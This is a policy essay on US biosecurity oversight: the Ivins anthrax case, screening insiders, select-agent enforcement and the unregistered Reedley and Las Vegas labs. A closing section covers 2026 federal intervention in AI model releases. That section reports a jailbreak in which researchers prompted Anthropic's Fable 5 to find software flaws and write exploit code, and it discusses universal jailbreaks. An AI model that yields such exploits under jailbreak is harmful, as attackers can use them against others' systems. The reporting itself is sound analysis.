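Bruce Ivins worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, from 1980. He killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him with sending the anthrax letters. The following month, the Justice Department announced that he had been the sole culprit. If the department was right, the worst biological attack in recent American history came from someone with authorized access to anthrax.

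Ivins had not undergone a security risk assessment when the letters went out, because Congress had not yet created it. Even today's list would not have excluded him in 2001. He had no criminal conviction or dishonorable discharge. He had been seeing psychiatrists and counselors, but the National Research Council explains that the list does not cover people who seek treatment voluntarily, even in a hospital.

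In 2009 a federal judge authorized a panel of outside specialists to study Ivins's psychiatric history. *The Amerithrax Case* (Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, 2011) concluded that he had a long history of mental disturbance when the Army institute hired him, which would have disqualified him from a secret-level clearance if officials had known of it. He had stalked members of a sorority and broken into its houses. In 2000 he told a counselor about a plan to poison a young woman. The panel thought officials could have found the disqualifying information in his medical records if they had pursued it. It also thought the records supported the Justice Department's conclusion that he mailed the anthrax letters.

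The panel read those records knowing whom the government had accused, so details that might have seemed sad or odd in 1999 looked like warnings. Its chairman, the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, was also a longtime consultant to the FBI. For both reasons, the panel's opinion about guilt is weaker evidence than its findings about what the Army overlooked, though neither reason means the panel was wrong about what the files contained.

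The case against Ivins never went to trial. The FBI relied heavily on genetic evidence linking the spores to a flask in his care, along with his unexplained late nights in the laboratory before the mailings. In 2011 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. Many other people had access to material from the flask, and some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have made so much dried powder unnoticed. Investigators had also spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government later paid him more than $5 million to settle a lawsuit.

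The policy question depends only partly on whether Ivins was guilty. The Ames strain was a laboratory strain, and if the spores came from a government laboratory, as Morse presumes, someone with access probably took them. Closer attention to Ivins would not have stopped a different insider.

### The arithmetic of rare threats

One response to the Ivins case is to test everyone's character before giving them access to dangerous pathogens. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a threat, and a test catches 90 percent of threats and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else.

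Of the 9,999 harmless people, the test flags 5 percent, or about 500. It has a 90 percent chance of flagging the one real threat. A person it flags therefore has only about one chance in 560 of being dangerous, even though the test sounds accurate. It would flag about 445 of the 8,902 people with clearances in 2024, nearly all of them harmless.

The test would have to flag no more than about one harmless person in 11,000 for half of those flagged to be real threats, and no psychological test comes near that. A second test of the same quality would cut the 500 to about 25, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's. Two questionnaires that both react to anxiety, for example, will flag many of the same anxious people.

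The National Research Council gives a similar example for the polygraph, with ten spies among 10,000 employees. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten, it also fails 1,598 loyal people. If they set it to fail only about 40 loyal people, eight of the ten spies pass.

Mental illness is also a poor guide. The National Research Council cites research in which imprisoned terrorists had no more mental illness than the general population. Screening out everyone with a diagnosis would exclude many good scientists and leave most potential terrorists in place.

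Some checks could still be useful, because some warning signs are much rarer among harmless people than a high score on a questionnaire. Suppose that half of all real threats have told someone of a plan to hurt a particular person, but only one in 5,000 harmless people has. In a group of 10,000 people with one real threat, this sign would flag about two harmless people and have a 50% chance of flagging the threat. On average, about one in five of those flagged would be dangerous. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why what Ivins told his counselor could have been more useful than any personality test.

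Such evidence is hard to obtain because it is in confidential medical files or colleagues' memories. Scientists who expect their employer to read their therapist's notes have a reason to avoid therapy, just as British gun owners have a reason to avoid the doctor.

### The debate over personnel reliability programs

Nuclear and chemical weapons programs had long used "personnel reliability programs", which can combine background interviews, medical and psychological examinations, drug tests, polygraphs and continuous monitoring. After the government named Ivins, officials considered requiring similar programs at every laboratory with select agents.

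In May 2009, NSABB advised against requiring the extra assessments. It found little evidence that they could identify a dangerous insider, and no objective way to turn their results into a decision. A credit check might reveal heavy debts, for example, but so many graduate students have them that the information means little. NSABB also feared that the most talented young researchers, who have other options, would choose a less intrusive field. That would leave fewer people working on vaccines and treatments, and might make the country less safe.

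NSABB reached this view without a briefing on the personnel side of the anthrax investigation. Most of its members' arguments concern tests in general and would still hold given the later findings about Ivins. Its confidence that existing measures dealt appropriately with insiders is harder to defend, because Ivins would still have passed under the strengthened rules.

The National Research Council reached a similar conclusion about testing later that year but put more weight on what happens after someone gets access. It cited research showing that people rarely commit such acts on impulse and usually give signs beforehand. It recommended training managers and colleagues to notice trouble and offer help early, and giving them a trusted way to report concerns. That research mostly looks back at people who did harm, so it doesn't show how many harmless people give the same signs. Reports from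 colleagues could therefore produce false alarms too, but a worried manager can begin with a conversation, which does less damage to a harmless person than a failed security test.

As a compromise, the stricter rules for Tier 1 require a suitability check and continuing assessment but leave much of the method to each laboratory. This allows for the differences between a university and an Army institute, but it also means the quality of the check depends on the employer, as it does for radioactive sources.

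Full reliability programs delay newcomers' access to laboratories. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at Ivins's old institute, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that she got into its highest-security laboratory in about a month in 1998. By 2010, newcomers waited six to nine months for background checks and psychological and medical testing before they could even train in a laboratory one level down.

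### Suspensions at Texas A&M and Fort Detrick

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* sets out a range of sanctions for violations that inspectors find. A laboratory with repeated or widespread problems can volunteer for a corrective action plan with deadlines and progress reports. If a danger is confined to one room, scientist or agent, the program can order the work involved to stop immediately. If there is an imminent danger, it can suspend the whole registration. It can revoke the registration of an organization that presents a threat because it is unwilling or unable to comply, or that cannot keep the material secure even in storage.

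A suspended laboratory must stop work but may keep its select agents locked up. Unlike in the Aurora case, regulators deliberately leave the material with the holder, because the laboratory normally has guards and barriers and moving the material would create other risks. This arrangement would be much less safe if the people under suspicion had access to the locked agents.

Texas A&M University lost permission for all its select agent work in 2007. A worker had caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that can cause months of fever, after cleaning an aerosol chamber in February 2006, and the university did not report it as the rules required. The Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, uncovered the infection through requests for public records. CDC stopped the university's work on the brucellosis bacterium in April 2007 and suspended the rest at the end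 of June, after learning that other workers had shown signs of exposure to Q fever. Its investigators then found unapproved experiments, people with unauthorized access and missing vials. The university paid $1 million in early 2008, and CDC let it restart that summer, once it had corrected the violations and inspectors had returned.

CDC suspended the registration of the Army institute at Fort Detrick in July 2019. A flood the year before had wrecked the steam plant that sterilized the institute's wastewater, and the chemical system that replaced it leaked and broke down. Inspectors also found that staff were not following safety procedures consistently and that some had not renewed their training. The institute repaired the system, retrained staff and in November got permission to resume a limited set of studies. It regained its full registration at the end of March 2020.

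Both cases show that the program will shut down powerful institutions, including the government's own. The threat is credible partly because a shutdown can be temporary. If the program could only revoke registrations, it would hesitate to end the Army's research on Ebola over a faulty wastewater system.

Inspectors found the problem at Fort Detrick, but an outside group exposed the one at Texas A&M, more than a year after the infection. Laboratories report their own incidents, although they have the most to lose by doing so. The 273 release reports in 2024 are reassuring in this respect, since they suggest that laboratories now routinely report small incidents.

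Counting vials is a weak safeguard against theft. In 2009 the Fort Detrick institute stopped most of its work to check its stocks and found more than 9,000 vials that its database did not list. Even an accurate count could miss a theft. NSABB points out that a thief needs only a tiny sample of a living organism and can grow the rest, so every vial could still be in its place. According to Morse, laboratories reported no thefts and one confirmed loss between 2004 and 2010. The loss was a fungus that disappeared during shipment, and the FBI concluded that it had been destroyed. That is a good record for shipments and storage, but it cannot rule out a theft like the one that may have preceded the anthrax letters.

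CDC and the Department of Agriculture, which run the program, also have laboratories that need registration, so they regulate themselves. In an investigation described in The Scientist's *Report Security Lapses in Handling of Deadly Pathogens*, the Government Accountability Office criticized this lack of independent oversight and found biosafety flaws at approved laboratories.

Other agencies sometimes intervene. In June 2026, federal prosecutors charged two researchers at Rocky Mountain Laboratories, a government laboratory in Montana, with conspiring to smuggle mpox virus into the country and lying about it, according to *Feds charge foreign nationals working at the National Institutes of Health*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Michigan. Officers had stopped them at Detroit's airport. The virus was deactivated, according to the Associated Press' *2 scientists charged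 with bringing deactivated mpox virus into the US*. The charges are allegations, and neither account suggests a plan to harm anyone.

### Did the rules make research more expensive?

In a 2010 study led by Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University, Dias and colleagues tried to measure how much the 2001 and 2002 laws had hindered research. They counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002 and compared the counts with the federal money awarded for each. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent. The results below come from CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010), and the last two columns are calculated from them.

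| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper | Rise relative to *Klebsiella* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times | n/a |

Dias and colleagues described a two- to fivefold loss of efficiency. However, *Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, even though no new security law applied to that research. Some coverage missed this, including Discover's *Study Patriot Act Made Anthrax Research 5-6x More Expensive*, which repeated a report that the comparison figures had stayed the same. Adjusted for the general rise, the cost per paper increased about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

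Even those figures probably overstate the effect of the rules, because biodefense funding rose sharply at the same time. If a field that publishes 17 papers on $1 million a year receives ten times as much money but can find enough trained people for only 30 papers, its output falls to three papers per million dollars without any new regulation. A comparison with *Klebsiella* research can correct for general trends such as higher salaries, but not for a funding increase that went mainly to other organisms.

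The laws alone also do not explain why the cost of anthrax papers rose so much more than that of Ebola papers, since the same laws cover both. Anthrax may have attracted more of the new money, or more of the anthrax money may have gone to vaccines and equipment, which produce few papers. The rules could also have disrupted anthrax laboratories more, since Ebola researchers already worked under the tightest containment.

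Morse adds that the study did not consider the kind of research funded, the rising cost of laboratory animals and of high-containment experiments with them, or the growing share of salaries that universities charge to grants. He works for CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed the original transfer controls, so he has a stake in the program's reputation. But his objections are sound, and Dias and colleagues acknowledged that they could not match funding to particular papers.

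Some of the cost certainly comes from the rules. Researchers told Casman that paperwork doubled the time some projects took, and that money for experiments went to guards, cameras and walls. They had to record precise volumes even when they moved material between containers in the same laboratory. About 40 percent of select agent researchers surveyed in 2004 and 2005 said they had used research funds for security upgrades. The cameras should count as a cost of security and the pointless records as waste, but the number of papers per dollar doesn't distinguish between the two.

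The laws did not drive scientists out of the field, although many had predicted they would. Dias and colleagues found more papers, authors and institutions after 2002. Newcomers left the field at a higher rate than before, which did not happen in research on *Klebsiella*. Some of those who left may have been students who finished their degrees and moved on. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew for Ebola but shrank for the part of anthrax research that did not use live, virulent bacteria, where the controls on possession should matter least.

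The creation of Tier 1 offers a cleaner comparison because its stricter rules applied to only 13 agents and took effect a decade after the surge in funding began. Researchers could compare work on the two groups of agents before and after the change, preferably within the same laboratories and with records of how staff spent their time. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93 percent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the security risk assessment as the most effective part of the regulations.

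### Pathogens outside the program

Registration controls laboratory stocks, but most select agents also exist in nature. Someone with microbiological training could isolate anthrax from soil or an infected animal without dealing with a supplier or joining a registered laboratory. Smallpox is the main exception, since it survives only in two official repositories. Registration protects best against smallpox and other agents that are hard to find in the wild. For the rest, it removes the easiest route, which is ordering from a supplier as Harris did in 1995, and lets prosecutors charge anyone found with an unregistered stock.

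The program's scope also depends on its list. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) notes that, outside the program, no general federal law on laboratory safety and security carries enforceable penalties. A private laboratory can work with dangerous microbes that are not select agents, and inspectors have no list of such laboratories or of those that should have registered but did not. The service's earlier *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* suggested that Congress could survey existing high-containment laboratories, require them or their staff to obtain certification, or broaden the program. Certifying every such laboratory would base control on the kind of facility, so the people working there would be checked even if the organisms they handled were not on the list.

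## Unregistered laboratories in Reedley and Las Vegas

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose sticking out of the wall of a warehouse that the city thought had been vacant for more than a decade. Inside she found about 1,000 mice and freezers full of vials, some labeled with the names of pathogens such as HIV. The business had no permission to run a laboratory there, but federal law may not have required it to register. In early 2026 police found similar material in a Las Vegas house linked to a man connected with the Reedley business.

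### The warehouse in Reedley

The man was Jia Bei Zhu, a Chinese citizen who called himself David He. His company, Universal Meditech, sold COVID-19 and pregnancy tests. The fullest account of the warehouse is *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, by the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The committee subpoenaed documents and photographs and interviewed local officials.

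A customer's lawsuit had exposed the material before any regulator did. In mid-2022 the customer got a court order to inspect the company's earlier premises in Fresno. The inspection revealed animal quarters and refrigerators holding pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers, according to *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California. Prosecutors say Zhu then moved to Reedley and renamed the company to escape the lawsuit, but the committee attributes the move to a fire and a threat of eviction.

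Harper reported the warehouse to Fresno County and the FBI. Local officials say the FBI closed its investigation about two months later because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction on the property. Each of the other agencies had authority over only part of the problem.

| Body | Its authority | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| City of Reedley | Building and fire codes | Got a warrant and inspected in March 2023 |
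| Fresno County | Local public health | Inspected in April 2023 |
| California health department | Laboratories and medical waste | Inspected in early May 2023 |
| CDC | Select agents and imported pathogens | Visited from May 2 to 4, 2023 |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Medical devices | Led the investigation that ended in fraud charges |

Local officials told the committee that they had spent months asking CDC for help and that its staff sometimes hung up on them. CDC responded only after their congressman, Jim Costa, intervened.

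The city and county were left to destroy the material, under court orders, in July and August 2023. It included 448 gallons of medical and biological waste. The cleanup cost $350,000, according to the Fresno Bee's *A biolab was found in Vegas* (2026), and the city used an old ordinance to try to recover the money from the property. The two governments also had to fight a $30 million lawsuit over the destroyed material, but it has since been dismissed.

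### What the vials contained

The CDC listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV, tuberculosis and the deadliest form of malaria. It took all the names from labels and did not test any samples. Thousands of other vials had unclear labels, coded labels or no labels, and nobody found the full key to the code.

When the county offered to pay to pack and ship samples to a testing laboratory, CDC replied by email that it saw no urgent need because most of what it could identify was neither a select agent nor a serious threat to public health. Local officials recall that a CDC official gave them a different reason in September 2023, saying the agency could not legally test a sample unless its label named a select agent. When they asked whether a terrorist could avoid a test by removing the label, the official agreed. The House Select Committee on the CCP found no law that prevented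 testing.

The email is better evidence of CDC's reasoning because it dates from the time of the decision. Under either explanation, the government decided whether to look further based on a label the holder had chosen. CDC's conclusion that there was no evidence of select agents means only that its staff saw no label naming one.

The evidence for Ebola is weaker still. Local officials and contractors clearing the warehouse in July 2023 reported a freezer labeled "Ebola" that held sealed silver bags without that label. The committee has written statements about the freezer's label, but nobody could produce a photograph, and a CDC official who had visited did not recall the label. Even a photograph of it would not show that the bags contained the virus. Local officials emailed CDC about the freezer one afternoon and had destroyed its contents by the time CDC replied the next morning. ABC30's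 *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026) attributes the freezer finding to CDC, but CDC's report does not mention the freezer.

The committee and the prosecutors also disagree about why Zhu kept the material. The committee found no evidence that he was making tests in Reedley, and saw no commercial reason to hold most of the pathogens. Prosecutors said in May 2026 that the FDA, CDC and FBI had traced the animals and pathogens in Fresno to a failed attempt to make COVID tests, and that neither posed a risk to humans.

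The prosecutors' explanation is plausible for some of the collection. A company developing a COVID test has to check that the test does not react to other respiratory germs, which could account for the tuberculosis and pneumonia bacteria. This is a weaker explanation for HIV or malaria, although the company had advertised malaria and hepatitis tests in the early 2010s. The assurance about risk is hard to extend to Reedley, because nobody tested the vials there and some of the freezers were failing.

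### Pathogens that need no federal registration

None of the 20 agents that CDC listed is a select agent. If the labels were accurate and complete, Zhu did not have to register with the Federal Select Agent Program, and his staff did not need FBI clearance.

Importing pathogens that infect humans requires a CDC permit, even if they are not select agents. CDC found no shipping records and decided it had too little evidence of a violation, but the committee says it found evidence of illegal imports. American laboratories had supplied many of the vials, and domestic purchases don't require an import permit.

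Most other federal rules on pathogen research are conditions of federal funding. About a quarter of such research in the United States takes place in the private sector, according to *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity* (Howell, 2026). A privately funded laboratory that buys tuberculosis bacteria from an American supplier may therefore need no federal permission to hold them.

State and local law still applied in Reedley, and the company violated it. The company was not on California's list of licensed laboratories and threw out dead mice without using a licensed medical-waste hauler. But these rules covered the building and the waste, and none of them required anyone to ask in advance whether Zhu, who was wanted in Canada, should have the pathogens.

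CDC planned to send the company letters explaining the rules on imports and select agents, and to put it on a watch list for import permits. The committee found it strange to treat suspected fraudsters like respected researchers. The letters reflect how little of the labeled material CDC regulated, but that does not excuse its failure to test the rest.

### The house in Las Vegas

Local reports also led officials to the second site. Police searched the house on January 31, 2026, after a tip, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. Sources told ABC News that the investigation began with a call about a code violation (*1,000 samples sent for testing after possible biological lab found*, 2026). Several visitors to the house had reported becoming seriously ill, Howell writes, but nobody has publicly established the cause.

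This time federal agencies took charge at once. The FBI had already connected the house with Reedley, and it sent 1,266 samples to a laboratory. *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (2026), a set of slides from the Southern Nevada Counter Terrorism Center (SNCTC), reports that tests on 15 of them found influenza A and B. The local police asked for the samples back, and more testing was due to follow.

In March, the FBI said that most of the items were consistent with parts for diagnostic test kits and that genetic sequencing showed the influenza was old and not engineered, according to KTNV's *Inside the Las Vegas biolab*. The FBI also found samples with patients' details from local medical facilities, which raised the possibility of fraud or other crimes. Many of the materials had decayed too much for the FBI to identify them definitively.

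If the FBI had picked the fifteen samples at random and found nothing worse than influenza, up to about 18 percent of the collection, or more than 200 samples, could still have been something worse (at the 95 percent confidence level). Investigators probably chose the most suspicious items first, which would make the result more reassuring than one from a random draw.

The house may have been used for storage rather than as a working laboratory. Investigators' documents indicate that Zhu had planned to open a medical laboratory in Las Vegas but abandoned the plan. According to the SNCTC, the material came from California and reached the house in late 2023. The decayed samples and the abandoned plan fit storage better than Howell's suggestion that Zhu kept a laboratory running there from federal custody. Zhu's lawyer denies that his client was involved in any laboratory at the house.

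### The criminal cases and the Chinese connection

In May 2026 a jury convicted Zhu on all 12 counts of fraud, distributing misbranded tests and lying to the FDA. He had sold more than a million COVID tests for nearly $4 million. Reedley's city manager, Nicole Zieba, told ABC30 she was surprised that none of the convictions concerned the biological material. Zhu has asked for a new trial. In October the court set a hearing on that request for November 16 and moved his sentencing, originally due in August, to December 14, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026).

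In Las Vegas, police arrested only Ori Solomon, who managed the house. Federal prosecutors charged him with having guns that his immigration status barred him from owning, then dropped the case in the spring, as KTNV reports in *Federal charges for property manager connected to Las Vegas illegal biolab dropped*. Prosecutors could charge him again. He still faced a state charge of improperly disposing of hazardous waste. That charge concerns hydrochloric acid, according to KTNV's *Police source describes falling deathly ill after entering garage*, although it comes under a Nevada law on weapons of mass destruction.

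Zhu imported the tests from China, and the House Select Committee on the CCP traced his earlier roles in companies linked to the Chinese state. A Canadian court had ordered him to pay 330 million Canadian dollars for stealing American intellectual property. The committee, which had only partial financial records, found more than $1.3 million in transfers from Chinese banks that it could not explain and suggested they could involve money laundering.

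Nobody has publicly shown that the Chinese government directed either site. The SNCTC lists Chinese interest in biological laboratories among its lessons from the case, but its slides give no evidence of it. Howell speculates that the laboratories could have been testing grounds for weapons designed with AI, but concedes that Zhu may be just an opportunistic criminal. The committee judged that the labeled pathogens, apart from the reported Ebola, did not fit a weapons program. The fraud convictions and the test-kit parts make ordinary crime the more likely explanation, but the Reedley vials were destroyed, so nobody can test them to settle the question.

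### How officials learn of unregistered holders

Regulators also find select agents themselves in places that never registered. CDC has counted at least 100 such discoveries since the current rules began in 2003, which works out to four or five a year. The count comes from Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), which summarizes a Federal Register notice of September 8, 2026.

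Many of these were forgotten stocks. A scientist had left and nobody took over the samples, or a vial carried an obsolete name for the organism. Some laboratories had stopped using a pathogen decades before the rules existed. The count mainly covers stocks that people found and were willing to report, so it cannot be used to estimate how many people are hiding something. Even for honest holders it is a minimum, because CDC had no dedicated form for discoveries and did not track them consistently.

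CDC proposes to state explicitly that anyone with an unregistered select agent must report it immediately, and to introduce a form for doing so. Comments closed on November 9, 2026. CDC estimates that all the program's paperwork would take 8,919 hours a year, an increase of 5,416, partly because its earlier estimate was too low. That averages about 39 hours for each of the 230 entities registered in 2024, although others will submit some of the forms.

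The proposal's weakness is that a laboratory manager who finds an old vial may think it safer to destroy it quietly than to report it. Holding a select agent without registration is a violation, so the report would be evidence against the laboratory. A promise not to penalize prompt reports would probably produce more of them, but neither the promise nor the form would get someone like Zhu to report.

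A lawsuit, a garden hose and a tip led to Zhu. A licensing office knows only about the people who apply, so it depends on building inspectors, suppliers and neighbors to find the rest, and they need to know whom to call.

### Remedies before Congress

Bills introduced in 2025 and 2026, including H.R. 5747 in the House and S. 4227 in the Senate, would create a national database of high-containment laboratories, give local officials a single federal contact point, and require distributors of pathogens to keep logbooks. H.R. 5747, which Costa introduced with support from both parties, would also have the government evaluate such laboratories regularly and set up a team to respond to suspicious ones. A companion proposal, H.R. 3099, would train local police and first responders to recognize biological threats. Both House bills were in a subcommittee in February 2026. Any bill that Congress has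 not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse.

The contact point has the strongest support from the Reedley case and should cost the least. It would have spared local officials months of calls and would place no burden on legitimate laboratories. But it would not give anyone new powers, and in 2026 the SNCTC still listed a lack of clear authority to regulate or investigate such sites as a problem.

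Logbooks would extend to pathogens a rule that already applies to some cold medicines. The House Select Committee on the CCP points out that buyers of pseudoephedrine, a methamphetamine ingredient, must show photo identification and sellers must record the sale. A supplier's log could have led investigators to Zhu's purchases. It would have been less useful for screening him, since he lived under a false name and a log does not require the seller to check with any authority that the buyer is suitable. It also would not cover patients' samples like those in Las Vegas.

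The database could miss the places that prompted it. "High-containment" usually means a laboratory built to biosafety level 3 or 4, with sealed rooms and controlled airflow. The Reedley warehouse had neither, and laboratories ordinarily handle most of the agents named on its labels at level 2. A database would have included the warehouse only if the law covered everyone who holds certain organisms, whatever the building, and Zhu had reported himself.

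Extending the select agent rules to more organisms would quickly increase the regulatory burden. Hospitals handle HIV and hepatitis samples every day, and teaching laboratories use harmless strains of *E. coli*. Covering all of them would require FBI checks on a huge number of people who pose little danger, and could delay diagnosis and research. Howell suggests a separate biosafety agency modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That would end CDC's conflict of interest as both regulator and laboratory operator, but Congress would still have to decide which organisms justify individual review.

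A less burdensome option is to require private laboratories only to file a notice if they hold the more dangerous unlisted pathogens, such as live tuberculosis cultures. Filing would take an honest laboratory perhaps an hour. Zhu probably would not have filed a notice, but an inspector who found such cultures in a warehouse could have checked a list and acted on the missing notice, without first proving fraud or finding a select agent.

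The city of Fresno and Fresno County have both adopted ordinances on private laboratories that handle infectious material, without waiting for Congress. Such ordinances help inspectors who already know of a laboratory, but an operator can avoid the ordinances by moving to a place that has none.

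## Federal approval of AI model releases in 2026

The Reedley warehouse escaped federal registration because none of the pathogens named on its labels was on the federal list of select agents. There is no comparable list for AI, because no federal statute requires a license to release a model. But in June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to release its newest model to about 20 companies first. Critics call this de facto licensing, while the White House says that no company needs its permission.

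### The order of June 2

Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, disclosed a model called Mythos on April 7, 2026, but declined to release it, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). Mythos was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and officials began drafting an executive order in response. A draft from May reportedly gave the government 90 days for a voluntary review of advanced models. The White House withdrew it after David Sacks, its former "AI czar", urged the president to reconsider, according to a Politico report that the law firm King & Spalding summarizes.

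President Trump signed a milder order on June 2. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help officials choose those partners. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before the public does.

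Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The clause gives agencies no new power to require a license, which is narrower than the bar on mandatory licensing that a White House official later described. Another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

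### How an export rule removed a product at home

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get an export license before giving any foreign national access to either version.

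The letter was of an established kind, in which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security privately informs a company that certain exports need a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the bureau has sent these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before it imposed broader public restrictions. This letter was broader than those, which concerned particular buyers, because it covered every foreigner in the world.

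The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Lutnick gave that risk as his reason.

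A rule about foreigners shut out Americans in three steps:

1. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". It applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees.
2. The department treated use of the model over the internet as a release of the technology, although the model itself stayed on the company's servers.
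3. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone.

The second step has the weakest legal basis. Mayer Brown points to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the bureau lacks that power now. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. The department lifted the controls within weeks, so the courts may never rule on the question.

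S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the letter and that no such review was required. Imposing the license requirement on Anthropic therefore took less consultation than granting it a license normally would, because the State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications.

### The evidence behind the letter

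Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The company understood that the officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. If those tests are right, then even with Fable 5 withdrawn, attackers could use other models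 to do everything that the Amazon report had demonstrated.

The tests came from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from that result, and they covered only the technique in the report. Anthropic also concedes that someone will probably find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, so a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 could give the public much of what Anthropic had reserved for trusted partners. That risk is a serious reason for caution, but it was just as present before the launch, when, by Anthropic's account, the US government had helped to test Fable's safeguards for weeks.

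*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports the administration's claim that Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic did not respond seriously. At the July hearing, Kessler would not confirm or deny a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He attributed such evaluations to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have tested both the old and the new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true if officials thought even strong safeguards were not enough for this model, but then a patch for one technique would hardly have resolved their concerns.

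### The controls come off

Lutnick relaxed the controls in two stages. On June 26 he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to the organizations named in an annex to his letter, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his June 30 letter as saying that a license was "no longer required" for either model, which ended the controls after 18 days. Fable 5 returned the next day.

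Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also stops harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official testing. According to DW, citing Reuters, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government.

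The June 2 order calls early access voluntary. Anthropic says the commitments build on nearly two years of joint testing, so it might well have made some of them anyway. But it had a strong commercial reason to make them while its best product was off the market.

Access to Mythos 5 also remained restricted after the controls ended. Cyprus Mail (2026) reported on July 11 that only some trusted American organizations could use it, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on wider access. Anthropic had restricted the model before any official asked it to, so the limit cannot be attributed to the government alone.

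### GPT-5.6 and the disputed green light

The White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of approved partners, according to Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios's source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 24 and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

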